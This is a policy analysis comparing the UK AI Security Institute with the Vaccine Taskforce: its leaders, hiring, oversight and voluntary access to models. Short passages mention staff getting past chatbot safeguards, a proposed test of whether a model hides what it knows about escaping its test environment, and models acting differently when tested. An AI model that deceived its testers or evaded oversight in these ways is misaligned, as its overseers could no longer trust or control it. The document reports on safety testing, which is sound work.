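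| | Kate Bingham | Ian Hogarth |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Managing partner of a biotech investment firm | Start-up founder and partner in a venture capital fund |
| Knowledge of the field | Biochemistry degree and almost 30 years of investing in drugs | AI investor and co-author of an annual report on AI |
| Time as chair | Seven months | Nearly three years by May 2026 |
| Personal holdings | Declared and checked before appointment | Sold, or gave up any gain from, four holdings within the unit's remit |
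| The firm's investments | No SV fund could invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies | Plural could invest in AI companies, but he took no part in decisions about those within the remit |
| Public money | Recommended deals to ministers | Permanent secretary of DSIT stayed accounting officer |

#### His investments

The DSIT document *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms of his appointment. He had four holdings within the taskforce's scope. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT considered out of scope. That sale was prudent because Faculty's chief executive had welcomed the new taskforce in the government's April announcement.

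Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in their price. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as if it might soon be worth $900 billion, according to the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). New stock would have diluted an early investor's stake, but Hogarth still gave up a very large gain. He told the newspaper that the decision had been "expensive" but right.

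The rules for his firm were looser than those for Bingham's. He continued his normal duties as a general partner at Plural, and the firm could still invest in companies the institute might study, as long as he stayed out of those decisions. He also agreed to withdraw from any government purchase involving a company in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his other businesses.

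That arrangement can work for a few months, which is how long Bingham served. It is harder to sustain for three years in a field that changes as fast as AI, because someone has to keep deciding which companies are "directly within scope". The institute's scope changed in 2025, and an AI company that seemed irrelevant to safety research could matter a lot to research on fraud. Ministers partly foresaw this problem in June 2023, when they promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed.

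#### His term and his powers

Hogarth's first appointment ran for 18 months, to December 2024, three times as long as Bingham's. DSIT then extended it twice, and the last end date in its register was 9 December 2025. But the New York Times described him as chair in May 2026, so the government must have kept him on.

The chair's powers seem to have shrunk as the institute grew. In June 2023 ministers presented him as the taskforce's leader and decision-maker. Three years later the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Director AISI* described the director and the chief research officer as "equal co-leaders", jointly responsible for strategy, delivery and reputation, and did not mention the chair. Bingham's steering group set the Vaccine Taskforce's strategy, whereas the institute's chair by 2026 looks more like the chair of a company board, with executives in charge below him.

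The institute kept an outside chair with close knowledge of the industry, and for longer than the Vaccine Taskforce did. But other people now direct the work from day to day, which was the job that made Bingham important, so on balance the institute has a weaker form of the taskforce's outside leadership.

### Who runs the institute

The institute's directors have come from government, intelligence and politics, and its scientific leaders mostly from AI companies and universities.

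| Person | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director, until 2025 | Prime minister's private office |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, September 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Business and politics |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer since August 2026 | Civil service |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, October 2023 to September 2026; then vice-chair | OpenAI |
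| Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | Chief scientist and research director | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, between them |

According to his official biography, the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*, Ilott had run the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce, which was separate from Bingham's taskforce, and then the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office. DSIT promoted him in August 2025, and Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the choice as confirming the institute's turn towards national security. Beaumont told Transformer that he wanted the institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security", whereas the Vaccine Taskforce was not generally described as a lasting body.

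Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointments of de Zoete and Burnikell. Burnikell is a career civil servant. According to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce and later ran the institute's research and evaluation teams. He therefore knows the work well, though he did not come from an AI company.

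De Zoete is harder to classify. He is the first director with a business career. He founded Look After My Bills, a company that switched people to cheaper energy suppliers, and sold it in 2019. According to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, he has since invested in over a hundred start-ups. But he has also worked in or around government, on and off, since 2010. As Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, he led the work to set up the institute he now directs.

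De Zoete's politics are also unusual for a civil servant. He had been a Conservative special adviser and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to leave the EU (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). In both jobs he worked closely with Dominic Cummings, who later backed the creation of the Vaccine Taskforce. The Labour government brought de Zoete back in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. DSIT said it had followed the recruitment rules, but would not tell Trendall whether it had advertised that job or considered anyone else. The institute did advertise for a director in June, two months before he took over, whereas Bingham was appointed without a competition.

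His many investments raise the same question as Hogarth's. If any of the companies he has invested in build or test advanced AI, the standard that DSIT set for the chair would require him to sell his stakes in them. The case for selling is stronger for a director than for a chair, because a director is involved in the institute's work every day.

The AI Security Institute's leadership combined officials and outside specialists in a similar way to the Vaccine Taskforce. Bingham's directors general at the taskforce were officials who worked alongside specialists from the drug industry. At the institute, Hogarth, an investor, was chair, Ilott, an official, was director, and people from OpenAI and DeepMind led the research.

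### Hiring from AI companies

The institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, about the same size as the Vaccine Taskforce in December 2020. Over 100 of them were technical staff, and DSIT (2026) gave the same figure in its annual report to Parliament the next month. The New York Times put the total at roughly 100, probably because it counted only the technical staff. At the Taskforce, 80 of 202 people came from outside the civil service. These measures differ, since a technical expert may come from inside government, for example from GCHQ, but specialists appear to make up at least as large a share of the institute as they did of the Taskforce.

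The AI Security Institute's staff came from companies, universities and non-profit research groups, according to its *About* page, which also describes the institute as "a startup in the government". Jade Leung is a good example of the kind of person it wanted. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and then worked for OpenAI, where she became governance lead in June 2022. A little over a year later she joined the institute, BusinessCloud reported.

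#### Pay and recruitment

Staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 a year in 2026, the New York Times found. *Research Director* (2025), a job advertisement the AI Security Institute published in August 2025, listed a salary of £105,000 to £145,000. The range for the director in 2026 was £100,000 to £162,500, so an experienced researcher may earn more than a director at the bottom of the scale. Technical staff receive a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary.

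This pay is high for the civil service but very low for the AI industry. Many of the staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to the New York Times. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts the institute's success in attracting such people among its main achievements. Bingham took no salary at the Vaccine Taskforce, but she served for only seven months.

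Slow hiring was an obstacle, as well as pay. Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition, while AI companies can take someone from application to first day in about a week. In 2024 the institute raised this problem with the civil service recruitment regulator, which can legally exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the service justify it.

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, called "Class Approvals". The commission agreed limits on the types of job and on how the institute would choose people, including technical and behavioural interviews. Within those limits, the institute could hire a small number of specialists without a full competition. The institute reported regularly on its use of the approvals, and the commission then raised DSIT's allowance.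 Other organisations have since adopted the method.

The commission's permission to hire certain people more freely was the nearest the institute came to the relaxed rules of 2020, when the Treasury let BEIS spend larger sums on vaccines without asking. The Treasury and the commission both kept their rules but approved a whole class of decisions in advance. Getting people was the obstacle for the institute, as getting money had been for the Vaccine Taskforce. The commission did not give its permission until 2024, at least six months after ministers had promised agility, so Hogarth recruited his first team without it.

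The institute also relaxed the civil service's usual nationality rules, but only for technical jobs. According to its *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for these and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, an American who studied at Harvard, leads the team that tries to break AI systems' safeguards.

#### Resigning or being on loan

Unlike Clive Dix, who was on loan to the Vaccine Taskforce from his company, most of these recruits were not secondees. Leung, for example, left OpenAI to join the institute. People appointed by exception are not permanent staff either, because they usually serve for a fixed period, but they have no employer to return to. The institute does take some secondees and consultants, whose benefits may differ, according to its careers page. As with the 80 outsiders at the Vaccine Taskforce, the official figures do not separate them from everyone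 else.

Hiring people outright is safer than secondment for a body that tests products. A secondee from OpenAI would be looking for faults in their own employer's system, and might have to go back and explain them. The Vaccine Taskforce had a milder version of this problem, and kept people who were developing vaccines out of the unit.

Former employees may still have a conflict of interest after resigning, because they may own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to return. Some staff told the New York Times that they thought of the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. If their next employer is likely to be an AI company, they have some reason not to offend the industry.

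In June 2023 Tech Monitor reported that other members of the taskforce would face rules on investments similar to Hogarth's. DSIT published Hogarth's interests under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies. The code does not cover ordinary researchers, so outsiders can check the chair's main holdings much more easily than those of the researchers who run the tests. The researchers' holdings matter more, because a chair is unlikely to know which of several thousand prompts a researcher tried on a model or left out.

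Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and Leung had worked at OpenAI, but the institute's findings make crude favouritism towards either company unlikely. The New York Times reported that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading AI model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude, and its staff recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These findings don't rule out subtler favouritism, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

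#### Who has left

The institute has had three directors in its first three years. Its careers page lists Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. In June 2026 it was looking for a new director and also for someone to lead its science, as set out in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*. In September Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

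Departures at the top are a bigger problem for the institute than they were for the Vaccine Taskforce, because the taskforce had signed its most important contracts by the time Bingham left, while AI companies keep releasing new models. The institute's advertisement for a director set a minimum of three years in the job but described this as a non-binding expectation. Senior departures do not show how quickly ordinary researchers leave.

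Ministers promised three traits in 2023, and the institute best preserved the one that put industry experts inside the team, doing the work themselves. It employs them in a way that suits testing better than secondment would.

### The line to the prime minister

In 2023 Hogarth was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Bingham had also worked under both a prime minister and a department, so on paper ministers had copied the arrangement quite closely.

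| Period | Prime minister | Department | Main personal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Rishi Sunak | DSIT | Hogarth, and de Zoete as the prime minister's adviser |
| July 2024 to July 2026 | Keir Starmer | DSIT | From August 2025, Leung as the prime minister's adviser |
| Since July 2026 | Andy Burnham | Cabinet Office | Leung, until the end of September |

The institute's link to the prime minister was strong under Sunak because he cared about the subject. The New York Times traced the institute to a meeting he held in Downing Street in 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. De Zoete worked for him in Downing Street, and Ilott came to the institute from his private office. A formal reporting line probably added little to these connections.

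The institute was nevertheless part of DSIT, and by 2025 it had an ordinary place in the hierarchy. The director worked under a director general, a post Ilott held from August 2025. Above them were the permanent secretary, who was the accounting officer, and the technology secretary. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, took responsibility for the institute in a reshuffle that autumn. The institute no longer claimed on its web page to report to the prime minister, only to have "backing from No. 10".

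The founding announcements described nothing like the ministerial panel that approved vaccine deals. The institute may not have needed one. The panel existed because a single contract could require consent from several departments, whereas one department can authorise the institute's spending, which is mostly on its own staff, research and computing. But the panel also required senior ministers to read the Taskforce's advice and then say yes or no. The institute can tell ministers that an AI model is dangerous, but no group of ministers has a standing duty to decide what to do about it.

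Leung restored some of the lost access from August 2025, when she became Starmer's adviser on AI while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. She probably saw more of Downing Street than Bingham, whose catch-ups with Boris Johnson were irregular. However, the access was Leung's personally rather than the institute's, and her second job covered economic growth and public services as well as safety. Transformer pointed out that the institute no longer had her full attention.

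#### The change of government in 2026

In July 2026 Burnham replaced Starmer and abolished DSIT, about a week after the department told Parliament that the institute was the world's leading government body of its kind. Vallance, who had proposed the Vaccine Taskforce six years earlier, left his post as science minister in the same reshuffle. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* that Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet.

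The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), Burnham also set up a new AI Taskforce beside his own office, to direct the government's AI strategy and use the technology for growth and better public services. Ministers gave the Foundation Model Taskforce a similar job in April 2023, before it turned to safety.

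The move ought to help the institute get its warnings heard. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, cited the Government Digital Service, which did well early on partly because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant departments to cooperate. But Ball also found AI policy more scattered than before, with the business and culture departments each taking a share, and thought it unclear how much of it Narayan would oversee day to day. In his first week, Burnham named the cost of living, devolution and social care as his priorities, but not AI.

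Leung's departure from Downing Street two months later removed the institute's most direct link to the prime minister, and the Cabinet Office said only that it would appoint a new adviser "in due course". The institute's leaders can still address Burnham themselves. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November, and the prime minister's office published it the next day. Bingham was less public when she complained to Johnson about the Treasury.

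The reporting line therefore became weaker, although the move to the Cabinet Office has partly reversed this. Bingham's line may not have lasted after she left either, but she needed it for only seven months, under one prime minister. The institute has already worked under three, and each time its access has depended on who was advising the prime minister and how much he cared about AI.

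## How testing AI differs from buying vaccines

The Vaccine Taskforce had to obtain vaccines that companies were eager to sell, while the AI Security Institute has to find out what could go wrong with AI products that companies can sell regardless of its findings. Both jobs are urgent and need people who are hard to recruit, but most of the other conditions that shaped how the Taskforce worked are different for the Institute.

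| | Vaccine Taskforce | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Enough doses of a vaccine that worked | An understanding of what advanced AI can do and how its safeguards fail |
| Measure of success | Doses, delivery dates, deaths prevented | No agreed measure |
| End point | A vaccine for everyone who needed one | None in sight |
| What it can offer companies | Money, indemnities, help with factories and trials | Free expert testing |
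| If a company refuses | Buy from another | Very little it can do |

In 2020 the British medicines regulator's work was much closer to the institute's than the Taskforce's was. The regulator's staff examined the evidence on each vaccine and decided whether the NHS could use it. Companies gave them the data because they needed the regulator's approval. The institute's staff also examine other people's products, but an AI company can release a model without the institute's approval.

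### What counts as success

A vaccine trial has a fairly clear result. Researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a dummy injection, then count how many in each group fall ill. The Taskforce could then track doses and delivery dates, and epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths the vaccines had prevented.

Tests of an AI model are rarely as conclusive as a vaccine trial. The institute's staff try to get a model to do something dangerous, or to get past the safeguards its developer has added. Success reveals a weakness, but if they fail, the model may be safe or they may have needed another week or a cleverer method. An AI model might also behave differently because it is being tested, which a vaccine cannot do.

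In July 2023, Jack Clark warned in *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* that evaluating AI was difficult, expensive and poorly understood. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, but he was writing in a personal capacity. Policymakers he spoke to often assumed that good tests for misuse already existed. One of his suggestions was a test for deception, in which testers ask a model how its test environment confines it and what it would need to escape, then look for signs that it is hiding what it knows. He admitted that this example might be wrong.

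In November 2026 the AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The institute's closest equivalent to a count of vaccine doses is the number of flaws it finds in AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release. This work is useful, but the number is hard to interpret. It could rise because the testers improved or because the models got worse, and it doesn't show how many flaws remain.

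The institute's goal is easier than the taskforce's in one respect, because anyone can copy a good test, whereas a dose used in Britain was unavailable to other countries. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. The institute has to be more careful about sharing methods for getting past a model's safeguards, since publishing them too early would help attackers.

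### Who acts on the findings

The company that made a model is usually the only one that can fix it. For example, OpenAI said in September 2025 that since May, the institute's staff had been testing the safeguards against people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI gave them unpublished information about the safeguards, along with versions of its models that would not refuse dangerous requests. The staff sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The company responded to some by changing the product, and to others by retraining its filters or enforcing its rules differently.

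Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the purpose of such testing in much the same way. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying the aim was to work with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used".

A voluntary system works well when the company agrees that a flaw matters. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by MPs, pointed out that such a system cannot guarantee action when the company and the public testers disagree.

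The institute's most prominent recent output was a judgement based on its wider work rather than a test of one model. In their letter of 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell told Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

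Burnham read out parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the day after it was sent. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. Liam Byrne chairs the committee that wrote the report on AI safety, and he had asked the question. Burnham answered with four principles:

- people must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
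- independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risks;
- governments and developers should aim to get the most benefit from AI while reducing the risks.

Burnham had also talked to AI companies and other leaders, so the letter was only one reason for his statement. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027, when the UK chairs it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the statement as a call for countries to act together.

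Getting a prime minister to respond within a day is impressive for an institute of about 200 people, but his response did not require any company to change what it was doing. By contrast, the UK signed its AstraZeneca contract the day after the ministerial panel approved it.

### Access by agreement

Clark listed access to models as his top priority and thought the taskforce could do nothing useful without it. He expected about 90% of the work to require only an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a company's model. Sometimes testers would need the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and their own computers to run it on.

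He also imagined the government telling a company that it could release a model only if official experts were able to test it first. British ministers have no legal power to say that, and the institute has relied on a series of voluntary arrangements:

- At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.
- The government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These covered many kinds of cooperation, including AI in public services as well as safety research.

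The memorandums are statements of intent that help both sides work together, but they do not give the institute a right to every new model by a fixed date. In May 2024, within months of the summit, another committee of MPs was concerned about reports that the institute could not get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly.

#### What each side wants

Bingham's team could offer vaccine companies money and practical help, whereas the institute can offer AI companies free testing by specialists, some of whom know things the companies do not. Clark thought governments were especially well placed to test for misuse because they could compare a model's answers with classified information. A company may also hope that cooperating will improve its reputation or make strict laws less likely.

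But a test may also delay a release, expose trade secrets or produce bad news, and a company racing its competitors could reasonably decide that the benefits are too small. The Taskforce could turn down Moderna's first offer and buy other vaccines, but if Anthropic withholds a model, the institute cannot find out what is wrong with it by testing one of OpenAI's.

The Taskforce and the vaccine companies both wanted the vaccines to work, and argued mainly about price and risk. The institute and an AI company can have conflicting aims, because the institute's most valuable finding might be that the company should not release a product on which it has spent billions.

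#### The American hold

The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

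The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That concern is reasonable if a model is good at breaking into computers. A senior American official told Politico that the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. If so, it is hard to explain how the institute tested so many American models before release, unless the policy was recent.

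The US changed its position after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes Narayan's confirmation on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation, after work with the developers and the US government. By then the September models had been public for almost three weeks. The institute could presumably have used them as an ordinary customer, but it was too late to find a flaw before release.

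According to Bingham, the Taskforce responded to a similar American threat to its Pfizer doses in July 2020 by agreeing binding terms. In 2026 the British government had no contract with the companies. A contract might not have stopped a determined American government in either case, but it would have given the companies a reason to resist.

#### Whether the law requires access

No British law requires a company to let the institute test a model. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this as one of ten gaps in the UK's protection against AI risks. Ministers also lack the power to stop a release, and companies do not have to report serious incidents.

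Others had been asking for such powers for some time. In July 2026 a research group proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, but that does not help the British institute.

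A British law would help less than a similar law in the United States, because most developers of the best models are in the US or China. The UK could ban a model from the British market, but a company might rather lose a few British customers than hand over its most secret work. The threat of a ban would probably still have some effect, since the UK is a sizeable market and other countries might copy the ban.

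A law on access would also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download. The institute can examine these as closely as it likes without permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall every copy. The same committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of them. Testers would need access to these models before release, and a foreign company has even less reason to give it.

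### Whether the money buys a portfolio

A portfolio in the Taskforce's sense is a set of separate bets on one defined outcome, and the buyer drops or enlarges each bet as results arrive. The institute funds several things at once, but most of that spending does not fit this definition.

The AI taskforce's first £100 million was about what the Vaccine Taskforce had expected to spend on its running costs alone. The money was probably enough for a body that tests models, but it could not have bought stakes in several competing AI systems.

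The institute later put its funding at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package included £100 million for a new laboratory that would use AI to protect against biological threats. This money greatly increases the state's ability to study AI, but expanding a testing budget is different from betting on several vaccines, as the taskforce did.

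#### Computing power

In 2023 the UK government also announced around £900 million for an "exascale" supercomputer, meaning one of the fastest in the world, and for a national pool of AI computing. It wanted the taskforce to help decide how to use this money. The Labour government shelved the supercomputer planned for Edinburgh in August 2024 and revived it the following June. Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol, opened in 2025, and ministers had promised the institute priority access to it.

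Clark had advised the taskforce to rent computers from commercial cloud companies because he thought government machines would be slow to set up, and the one in Edinburgh was. The institute hardly needs a supercomputer to test a model through an API, since the developer runs the model. It needs its own machines mainly to study open-weight models and do original research.

The production line in Wrexham could fill vials with whichever vaccine succeeded, and a computer can similarly run whichever AI model turns out to matter. Both are ways of preparing for an uncertain future, but neither is a portfolio, which spreads investment across several candidates.

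#### Grants

The institute's research grants are closer to buying vaccines than its testing is. It announced £8.5 million in 2024 for work on "systemic" safety, which means helping society withstand the effects of AI, and funded 20 projects in the first round. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The fund began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, with contributions from OpenAI and other partners. Its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries.

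Like the vaccine purchases, these grants spread money across many ideas, most of which will probably fail. But the grants average at most £450,000 each (£27 million across 60 projects), whereas the Taskforce paid an average of £183 million upfront on its first five contracts. There is also no single result that would let the institute stop. If one project found a better way to detect deception and another proved when one AI system can safely check another, the institute would want both, whereas one good vaccine reduced the need for the next.

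A second round lets the institute put more money into approaches that have done well. But alignment research has no equivalent of a large clinical trial that would show within months which projects to drop. The projects may also share assumptions about how developers will build future AI. If those assumptions are wrong, many projects could fail together, as the vaccines would have if the spike protein had been a bad target.

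Opinions differ on whether the institute should give grants. Clark ranked them last, because they can be "a spectacular waste of time and money", and suggested waiting until testing had revealed gaps in the research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against becoming a research funder, because this could overstretch its technical staff. They would rather it worked with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on one or two "big bets", such as ways to verify what AI developers claim. The case for grants is that the institute cannot employ everyone with a good idea, and that the Alignment Project is cheap compared with what companies spend on making models more capable.

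#### Testing several companies' models

The Taskforce needed at least one vaccine to work, so each extra vaccine in its portfolio improved its chances. The institute tests models from several developers, but each extra model is another possible source of harm, because one dangerous system can do harm however safe the others are.

As an illustration, if each of seven models had an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one had such a flaw would be 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. The Taskforce's chance of at least one success from seven vaccines came from the same formula, but here each additional model raises the chance of a bad outcome. The institute therefore needs to test all the important models, and cannot make up for missing one by testing the others more thoroughly.

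### A job with no end date

The Taskforce could close in 2022 because it had bought the vaccines and other bodies could manage supplies. The institute's work has no similar end point, because developers keep releasing new models and tests of last year's models are of limited use for judging this year's. In September 2026, three new models were released on one day.

Some people wanted a lasting body from the beginning. In June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national AI laboratory called Sentinel, Times Higher Education reported. It would test AI and learn how to control it, and would become part of an international system of regulation within five years. They also wanted to strengthen the Foundation Model Taskforce. They preferred having no such laboratory to funding one too poorly to matter worldwide. Google DeepMind's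 budget had been about £1 billion a year, so meeting that standard would be expensive.

The institute now has the work and funding of a permanent body, and its duties are growing. It is helping the National Cyber Security Centre plan for incidents involving AI agents, and Narayan wants it to help shape international technical standards. Both jobs need staff who will stay for several years. They also widen the institute's remit, a risk Bingham avoided in May 2020 when she chose not to take on treatments as well as vaccines.

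The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department and has no legal powers of its own. After the 2024 election, the government promised to put it on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By November 2026, the UK still had no legislation on the safety of frontier AI.

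Even the promised law might not have given the institute a right to test models, since the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with companies. A law that only established the institute would make it harder for ministers to abolish it, and might protect its staff from pressure to soften findings. Compelling companies to cooperate would require a further power, which could go to a separate regulator that relied on the institute's expertise. Keeping the two bodies separate might preserve some of the trust that makes companies willing to share more than the law requires.

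In a September letter to Byrne's committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Better reporting would fill one of the gaps the MPs identified, but not the gap in access.

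### How useful the comparison is

The comparison with vaccines is most helpful as an argument for acting early. Just as the Taskforce bought vaccines before it knew whether they would work, the government in 2023 paid for a team of AI specialists before it knew how dangerous the technology would become. If the dangers had turned out to be small, the government would have lost perhaps a few hundred million pounds. Without the team, it would have had to start recruiting in 2026, when AI was developing faster and the best people cost even more.

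The Taskforce also showed that specialists need to be inside the government, where they can question companies as equals. Clark made the same point about AI, warning that officials without technical skills would end up believing whatever the industry told them. He estimated that a useful team could start with only 15 to 20 people. In both cases, ministers also had to make decisions before the science was clear.

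But the comparison misleads about how to deal with companies. It suggests that speed, talent and good relations with industry are enough, as they nearly were for a buyer with billions of pounds to spend. A tester needs some distance from the companies and a way to insist on access when they refuse. Fear of discouraging investment or annoying the United States could explain the lack of a law on access just as well as a line in a press release. Still, a government that thought of the institute as a buyer would have had little reason to consider what to do if a company refused.

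In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (October 2026) used a better comparison, the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children who worked in the mills, but the state had nobody to enforce them. The institute has the opposite problem, because it has over a hundred technical experts but no equivalent of the inspectors' legal right to enter a mill.
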